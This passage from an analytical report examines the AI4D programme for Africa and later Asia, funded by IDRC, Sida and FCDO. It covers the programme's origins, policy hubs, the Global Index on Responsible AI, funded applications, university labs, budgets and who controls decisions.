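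They discussed policy, skills and applications, which again correspond to the three layers. AI4D's *A roadmap for artificial intelligence for development in Africa* gives the main proposals:

- Thirty African countries should have AI policies and strategies within five years. At the time, only Kenya among 46 sub-Saharan states had a task force working towards one.
- Africa should create a "pipeline" of 400 PhDs in AI, data science and related fields within five years. It is unclear whether this meant 400 graduates or 400 students in training.
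- Universities, companies and public institutions should invest a billion US dollars in joint research and innovation. The roadmap's introduction places this within five years too, but its section on applications gives no date.
- Every African country should have an AI centre of excellence by 2030.

Nobody had committed money to these ambitions. Naser Faruqui, IDRC's director of technology and innovation, told AI4D at the workshop that participants did not yet have a full consensus, though he saw general agreement on innovation, research capacity and policy. Participants also thought that copying policies from the Global North would not serve Africans, much as Smith and Neupane had warned. They wanted to bring in French- and Portuguese-speaking countries, and some wanted to begin teaching AI in primary school.

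IDRC had similar plans for other regions. In the *Government AI Readiness Index*, Clancy, Hung and Perini, who all worked at IDRC, mention a workshop in Mexico City and another planned for Asia in late 2019. They also repeat the Nairobi figures as scenarios for closing the gap in AI readiness. That year's index ranked 194 countries and territories on how prepared their governments were to benefit from AI, and no sub-Saharan country was in the top 50.

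### The launch with Sida

IDRC and Sida were funding AI research together before they launched AI4D Africa. In June 2020, Dalhousie University's *COVID‑19 Global South Artificial Intelligence and Data Innovation Program* (2020) advertised a joint scheme worth 10 million Canadian dollars for AI and data projects on the pandemic. The scheme was open to low- and middle-income countries in general.

The first call for African policy centres followed on 30 September. AI4D's *Call for Proposals for Policy Research Centres* (2020) offered 2.5 million Canadian dollars over three years for two centres, one English-speaking and one French-speaking. IDRC and Sida would fund only established, independent non-profits in Africa, not new think tanks. This requirement met the condition on local research much better than the earlier grants had. The centres would do research and advise governments, which was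 close to what Smith and Neupane had wanted from centres of excellence. The suggested topics included employment, accountability, surveillance, human rights and political manipulation, the last of which had no recommendation of its own in the white paper.

IDRC dates the launch of the programme itself to December 2020. IDRC's *Meet the AI4D Africa partners leading policy research* describes a four-year partnership worth 20 million Canadian dollars. (IDRC now gives the dates as 2020 to 2025 and calls it a five-year partnership.) The three pillars, as IDRC's *AI4D Africa Mid-Term Evaluation* (2023) sets them out, are:

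- **Policy research**, through the policy centres, a French-speaking network and an observatory on responsible AI, meaning AI that is safe, inclusive, respectful of rights and sustainable.
- **Responsible innovation**, through research networks on subjects such as agriculture and education, and small grants to young businesses and community organisations.
- **Talent**, through university laboratories and scholarships for doctoral students and early-career academics.

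The policy and innovation pillars match the white paper's layers on policy and applications, respectively. The talent pillar is narrower than infrastructure and skills, since it leaves out computing power and shared data. IDRC funded labelled datasets separately through the Lacuna Fund, which it financed with Google.org and the Rockefeller Foundation.

The programme was also much smaller than earlier plans. Smith and Neupane had proposed a global fund, and IDRC had hoped for one with many donors, but AI4D Africa had two donors and covered one region. Its budget was about 1.5% of the billion dollars that participants in Nairobi had suggested, though they had expected the money to come from many institutions.

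### Two accounts of the origin

AI4D's official timeline begins with the white paper in 2018 and goes straight to the launch in 2020, omitting the map, the 2019 grants and the Nairobi workshop. Shawe-Taylor and Orlič do not mention the white paper. They write that the map "helped bootstrap" a series of African projects and led IDRC to fund the network in 2019.

In a 2023 call for evaluators, IDRC wrote that the white paper's agenda "forms the basis" of its current approach, and that it and Sida launched AI4D Africa in response. IDRC's *Combating inequality with responsible artificial intelligence* also calls the paper the basis for much of its AI research programming. Both statements come from the paper's publisher and date from years afterwards. Better evidence is the web page for the Nairobi workshop, *Network of Excellence in Artificial Intelligence for Development (AI4D) 2019*, which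 refers readers to the white paper for more information about the AI4D initiative, so the organisers were already connecting the two more than a year before the launch.

Early evidence also favours the map. In the plan on Devex, IDRC says it is "building on" the map and doesn't mention the white paper. The August 2018 announcement also goes directly from the map to the African network.

Shawe-Taylor and Orlič may owe more to the white paper than they acknowledge. They write in their essay that AI can "facilitate scientific breakthroughs, improve medical diagnoses, increase agricultural productivity", which matches Smith and Neupane's executive summary word for word, and the surrounding sentences are nearly the same. Shawe-Taylor and Orlič could have taken the passage from another IDRC document that borrowed it, but either way the white paper's language had reached the people building the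 network.

They also suggest that the success of the small projects helped secure larger funding, including the partnership with Sida. The projects that began in 2019 may have helped, but the 11 projects in the outreach grant started on 15 September 2020, only two weeks before the call for policy centres, so their results can't have influenced the decision.

The two accounts are compatible if the white paper gave IDRC its arguments and the structure of its programme, while the map and the charity gave it contacts in Africa. The matching pillars alone would be weak evidence of the paper's influence, because almost any AI programme of the time might have covered policy, applications and training. They are stronger evidence here because IDRC had already used the paper's layers, in nearly the same words, on a page that featured the paper.

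African AI research predated both the paper and the map. The Makerere group had published its malaria work in 2014. A 2019 abstract for a workshop at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, lists several African initiatives that were already training people. They include Deep Learning Indaba and Data Science Africa, which run events for researchers and students, as well as Data Science Nigeria, the competition platform Zindi and a master's programme in machine intelligence. IDRC acknowledged this earlier work when it described AI4D Africa as building on "already thriving" communities.

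Knowledge 4 All depended on these communities, finding projects through local chapters of Deep Learning Indaba in 30 countries and ranking the applications with Baobab, a system on the Indaba's website. When IDRC and Sida invited proposals for their policy centres in 2020, applicants submitted them through an AI4D site also called Baobab.

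## What the programme did with the agenda, 2020 to 2026

AI4D has had two phases. IDRC and Sida funded the first, AI4D Africa, from 2020. The second began in 2024, runs until March 2029 and also covers Asia. IDRC's main partner is now the UK's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (FCDO), which absorbed DFID in 2020.

FCDO's *Annual Review* (2025), which covers the second phase's first year, is the most detailed public account of the results. FCDO gave the programme an A+ for exceeding its targets, but the official who leads the programme also led the review, and some of the targets were easy. For example, grantees produced 19 working and conference papers against a target of 10, and FCDO recommended setting more realistic targets. In September 2026, Vota's *FCDO Promises to Halve the Digital Divide* still described the 2025 review as the most recent one published.

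In early 2024, IDRC commissioned Genesis Analytics, a South African consultancy, to evaluate the first phase of AI4D. According to FCDO, the evaluators credited AI4D with investing early in African AI and promoting its ethical use. They wanted it to connect its partners better with one another and with the governments and companies that might need their work. They also said the innovation networks should do as much research as invention. IDRC changed the networks accordingly and paid two grantees to coordinate the labs and the policy hubs. FCDO's summary includes no figures for what the first phase achieved.

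### Policy and regulation

The programme followed the white paper most closely on policy. In its first year it issued nine calls for proposals, and the winning African organisations received between 300,000 and 1.2 million Canadian dollars each, according to IDRC. Research ICT Africa became the policy hub for southern Africa, and a law centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi became the hub for East Africa. Niyel, an advocacy firm in Senegal, built the French-speaking network. IDRC also supported the African Union's development agency in drafting a model AI policy for governments.

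By April 2025 the programme's grantees had helped draft national AI strategies in Senegal, Ghana, Nigeria, Kenya, Uganda and South Africa, as well as the African Union's continental strategy. FCDO counted 11 new policies or regulations that drew on the programme's evidence, but it doesn't say what the grantees changed in them. The count therefore shows that governments consulted the grantees, but not how much difference the grantees made.

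Liability and redress look like the largest gap. Neither IDRC's account of its first policy partners nor FCDO's review describes a project on either subject. The strategies may touch on them, but the white paper had called for research on both.

#### AI safety in Cape Town

The programme has also taken up AI safety, which the white paper largely set aside. In 2023 IDRC and FCDO announced their partnership at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. They now fund an African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security, which the University of Cape Town runs with the Global Center on AI Governance, a South African think tank.

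The hub works on making AI systems reliable and protecting them from attack. In a major project there, researchers are working with community organisations to classify and record cases of harm to women and girls, according to the Global Center on AI Governance's *Annual Report 2025/2026* (2026). A paper by the Center on an African agenda for AI safety covers disinformation, surveillance, bias, cybercrime and job losses. Most of these risks, now labelled AI safety, were already in the white paper, including the two for which it had no specific recommendation. The hub therefore departs less from the 2018 agenda than its title suggests.

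#### From baseline surveys to the Global Index

The 2018 map was only a partial baseline, and IDRC followed it with Miller and Stirling's *Government Artificial Intelligence Readiness Index 2019*. Being ready to use AI is different from using it well, and the 2020 edition added a ranking for responsible use. Computer Weekly's *UK and US marked down on responsible AI* reports that the two countries did much worse on this ranking than on readiness.

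In 2022 IDRC and Canada's foreign ministry put 3 million Canadian dollars into a new measure, the Global Index on Responsible AI. For the first edition, in 2024, 160 researchers gathered evidence in 138 countries and jurisdictions, according to IDRC's *The Global Index on Responsible AI calls for better human rights protections*. They graded each country on human rights, governance and capacity, looking in each area at laws and policies, government action, and the work of others such as charities and universities. The foreword to the *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2024) acknowledges that no index has a flawless method.

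The Global Center on AI Governance released the second edition in Cape Town on 8 July 2026. It covers 135 countries, and the evidence dates from November 2023 to September 2025. The Center hired a local expert in each country to collect evidence on five subjects: public services, ethics and sustainability, inclusion, labour and skills, and safety. It then scored each country out of 100.

The average score on the index was about 35, and Africa's average of 22 was the lowest of any region, according to the Global Center on AI Governance's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*. The researchers found 170 cases of African laws or policies covering one of the index's topics, but only 21% of these were legally enforceable. This qualifies the programme's success with national strategies, because Smith and Neupane had asked for regulation that weak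 institutions could manage, and most of what African governments have adopted so far is guidance, strategies and drafts.

The index meets much of the 2018 request for a baseline survey. It records policies, regulations and work on skills, and its two editions came out two years apart, about as often as Smith and Neupane wanted. It is a less useful record of applications and open datasets, which they also wanted to track.

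#### Judging the programme by its own index

FCDO and IDRC measure the programme's success on policy by how many African and Asian countries improve their score on the Global Index, which they also fund. The Center that produces the index has other AI4D grants to influence African policy, through the safety hub and the African Observatory on Responsible AI, and its staff have contributed to government AI strategies. It is therefore scoring policies that it also tries to improve, and its funders will use those scores to judge the programme's policy work.

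This doesn't mean that anyone has adjusted a score. The local experts provide some protection, as does the Center's plan to publish all the evidence for outsiders to check. But FCDO wrote in April 2025, before the researchers had collected any evidence, that it anticipated "a positive result". An evaluator with no stake in the programme would be more convincing.

The Center revised the index between editions, changing the dimensions and distinguishing more clearly between having a policy and implementing it. A country's score could therefore rise or fall without any change in its policies, unless the Center rescores the 2024 evidence by the new method.

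Even a real improvement might have causes other than AI4D. The Global Center on AI Governance found that the average number of topics covered by national policies rose between editions from 2.5 to 4.7 in the Global South, but also from 8.2 to 11.1 in the Global North, where AI4D did not operate. Four of the six African countries that scored above the world average in 2026 (Nigeria, Kenya, Ghana and Benin) had received help from AI4D grantees with their strategies. Senegal, South Africa and Uganda had also received this help but are not among the six. A better test would compare countries in the programme with similar ones outside it.

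#### Employment, seven years later

Employment had been on the agenda since 2018, but the early studies IDRC highlighted were about who works in AI. One, from the Strathmore centre, found that women made up 29% of Africa's AI workforce. Another described how men dominate financial technology companies in four African countries. Neither measured how AI was affecting the jobs of farm workers, clerks or drivers.

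A dedicated call came only in August 2025, when IDRC and FCDO offered up to four grants of up to C$1 million each for research on AI's social and economic effects in sub-Saharan Africa (IDRC, *Call for concept notes*, 2025). The suggested questions include how AI affects informal workers, whether it is removing entry-level jobs, and whether productivity gains raise workers' incomes. These questions suit African conditions much better than the American occupation scores behind the 85% estimate for Ethiopia, because informal work accounts for about 85% of employment on the continent.

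The delay mattered because, as IDRC and FCDO write in the call, African AI strategies have "an inadequate evidence base on the consequences for jobs, productivity and inequality". Their own grantees had helped draft several of these strategies. The projects can last three years, so full results may not arrive until around 2029, when the programme is due to end.

Genesis Analytics helped to choose the research questions. Its *Learning Agenda on the socio-economic and political impacts of AI in Africa* (2025) sets out the main gaps in knowledge, and the call refers applicants to it. Both documents repeat a forecast that AI could add 2.9 trillion US dollars to Africa's economy by 2030 and create half a million jobs a year. The forecast also appears in AI4D's *AI in Africa* (2024), another Genesis study. The same consultancy has thus evaluated the programme, publicised an optimistic forecast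 for it and helped to set the questions that might test the forecast.

### Applications

By 2024, AI4D's networks had produced nearly 100 locally led innovations, according to IDRC's *Annual Report 2023-2024* (2024). The main African networks in the first phase worked on farming, education, and maternal and reproductive health. The second phase added one on gender, as well as health networks that also cover Asia, Latin America and the Middle East.

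A team in Ghana trained a neural network on 25,344 recordings of mosquito wingbeats, and it classifies the insects correctly 92% of the time. Another group worked with women farmers in Nigeria on a tool for growing and selling a local yellow pepper, the kind of participatory design Smith and Neupane had in mind. The education network supported software that translates spoken English into Kenyan Sign Language.

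The inventions have had few users relative to their number. In its 2025 review, FCDO counted one innovation that had scaled, a maternal health service called PROMPTS, which uses AI to sort incoming messages. It reported 1,100 people reached in the previous year and attributed them to projects from the African maternal health network, mostly chatbots. One of these, a Kenyan chatbot that answers young people's questions about HIV in English, Swahili and slang, had about 500 users.

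The 1,100 is probably a rough estimate, because it matches the target exactly and FCDO had no breakdown by sex or disability. FCDO called it a baseline and had not expected to scale anything in the first year, though this was more than four years after the launch of AI4D Africa. It is also unclear what counts as scaling, since FCDO describes a South African network of 30 air-quality sensors as "successfully scaled" but leaves it out of the count.

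Evidence on whether the tools help people has also come late. In September 2025 Community Jameel, a philanthropic organisation, announced the AI Evidence Alliance for Social Impact with FCDO, IDRC and two research organisations, IDinsight and the Abdul Latif Jameel Poverty Action Lab (J-PAL), best known for randomised trials. The alliance has £2.75 million to study the benefits and harms of AI tools in Africa and Asia (J-PAL, 2025). Its purpose closely matches the white paper's recommendation on social impact, but by then IDRC had spent years funding inventions.

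Another recommendation, bias testing before release, is at an earlier stage. AI4D funds mentors at the African Centre for Technology Studies in Nairobi, who were helping 13 innovators refine and expand their tools responsibly. The mentors can use an audit tool from the German aid agency GIZ, but FCDO doesn't mention a required test. FCDO knew of no published research on using such mentoring tools in Africa, so the Centre has to work out the method as it goes.

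### Infrastructure and skills

Smith and Neupane hoped for centres of excellence, and AI4D's nearest equivalent is its university laboratories. In its review, FCDO counts 12 of them at public universities in 11 African countries, but it also lists the ones in Nigeria and Ethiopia as "soon to be established", which leaves ten in operation at the time. IDRC is the sole funder of the laboratories in Mali and Burkina Faso.

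One established laboratory, at Kwame Nkrumah University of Science and Technology in Ghana, produced three public datasets in a year, covering Ghanaian accents in English, crop diseases, and farming under solar panels. Its principal investigator contributed to the national AI strategy, and the French embassy gave the laboratory a further 1.03 million euros.

The programme supported 19 graduate students and postgraduates, seven of them women, in the year to March 2025. The total beat the target of ten but is far below the 400 PhDs proposed in Nairobi in 2019.

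The programme now includes languages and computing power. AI4D and the Gates Foundation have agreed to invest 8 million pounds in a hub for African languages. They also planned to give African researchers access to computing power, with the American aid agency USAID as a third funder. Neither project had produced results by April 2025. FCDO's review mentions no research on the benefits and risks of openness, the last of the fifteen recommendations.

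Progress on inclusion was mixed. Seventeen researchers at the Ghanaian laboratory were working on devices for disabled people, including a wheelchair and aids for people with impaired sight or hearing. But none of the 19 students had a disability, and none of the six datasets the programme produced that year was specifically about gender or disability. The Nairobi mentoring centre was offering seven scholarships for disabled researchers. Too few disabled women responded, so the centre redesigned the competition and assessed women and disabled candidates together.

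### Who pays

The second phase has a budget of 63.6 million pounds, or over 110 million Canadian dollars at the exchange rate the funders used in 2023. That is more than five times the first phase's 20 million Canadian dollars, but the second phase also absorbed other IDRC projects. AI4D lists 15 million Canadian dollars for a global health programme and 3 million for the index. When these are added to the original 20 million, the second phase is about three times as large as the earlier projects combined.

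FCDO is contributing 53 million pounds, or five-sixths of the total. It had paid out only about 6.5 million by April 2025, so most of the money was still unpaid when the British government began cutting aid from 0.5% to 0.3% of national income. According to Bond (2025), a network of British aid charities, FCDO's programme budget for aid is due to fall by a third, from 9.3 billion pounds in 2024/25 to 6.19 billion in 2027/28.

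FCDO has not announced a cut to AI4D. In September 2026 Vota still described the 53 million pounds as a commitment, but he could not find out which budget it came from. FCDO's plans for the next three years had only one line for digital work, worth 70 million pounds, and AI4D would take roughly half of that if it were funded from there. Vota also complains more broadly that governments in countries such as Kenya and Ghana plan around British promises and may find out too late that the money is missing.

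USAID helped to fund the first Global Index and belonged to a group of donors that coordinates spending on AI for development. After the US government restructured the agency, FCDO listed it only as a past participant. FCDO has continued to announce new work, including a separate programme on AI for weather forecasting, crop engineering and drug discovery. FCDO's *Launching AI for development science breakthroughs* describes this programme as building on AI4D.

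### Who decides

Africans lead much more of the research than they did in 2019, when a British charity managed the first network. They now run the policy hubs, the laboratories and the African networks. The 2025 call on employment required the lead organisation to be registered in an eligible African country, although partners could come from elsewhere. The Global Index is a South African project with researchers around the world.

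One senior official from FCDO and one from IDRC make up the executive committee, which approves the plans, policies and budgets for the whole programme. A second body, also made up of FCDO and IDRC staff, handles operations. The funders' rules can also limit whom the programme supports. IDRC expects to apply new Canadian restrictions on researchers with ties to certain foreign institutions, which could exclude some applicants in Asia.

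AI4D replies that partners in developing countries lead its activities and that their advice has shaped its design. There is some evidence for this, since FCDO and IDRC consulted local experts about the languages hub and held a large workshop before expanding into Asia. Applicants to the employment call could also propose their own questions, but only within four themes the funders chose. One theme was "AI colonialism", so the funders were at least willing to pay for research that might criticise arrangements like their own.

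Gender equality is the donor priority that most clearly met resistance. Between 2022 and 2024, IDRC and Sida paid outside specialists to help four African hubs and laboratories include it in their research. Gilsdorf, Kelleher, Mabyeka and colleagues collected participants' reflections in a draft blog post, *What does it take to achieve integration of gender equality and inclusion*. One scientist recalled wondering, "When will the gender experts ever stop forcing things down others' throats?" Others described anxiety, confusion and fatigue from earlier training. Many said they had changed their minds after working on the subject in their own projects, and one had become an advocate for it. The specialists who ran the training also wrote the post, so it probably favours participants who changed their minds.

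More money could make local control harder. FCDO worries that new funding for languages and computing will overwhelm the relatively few African institutions able to manage it. IDRC was therefore considering giving the grants to larger intermediary organisations, which would also help African institutions strengthen their financial management. Depending on which organisations it chose, this could bring back the 2019 arrangement, in which non-Africans held the budget for research done by Africans.
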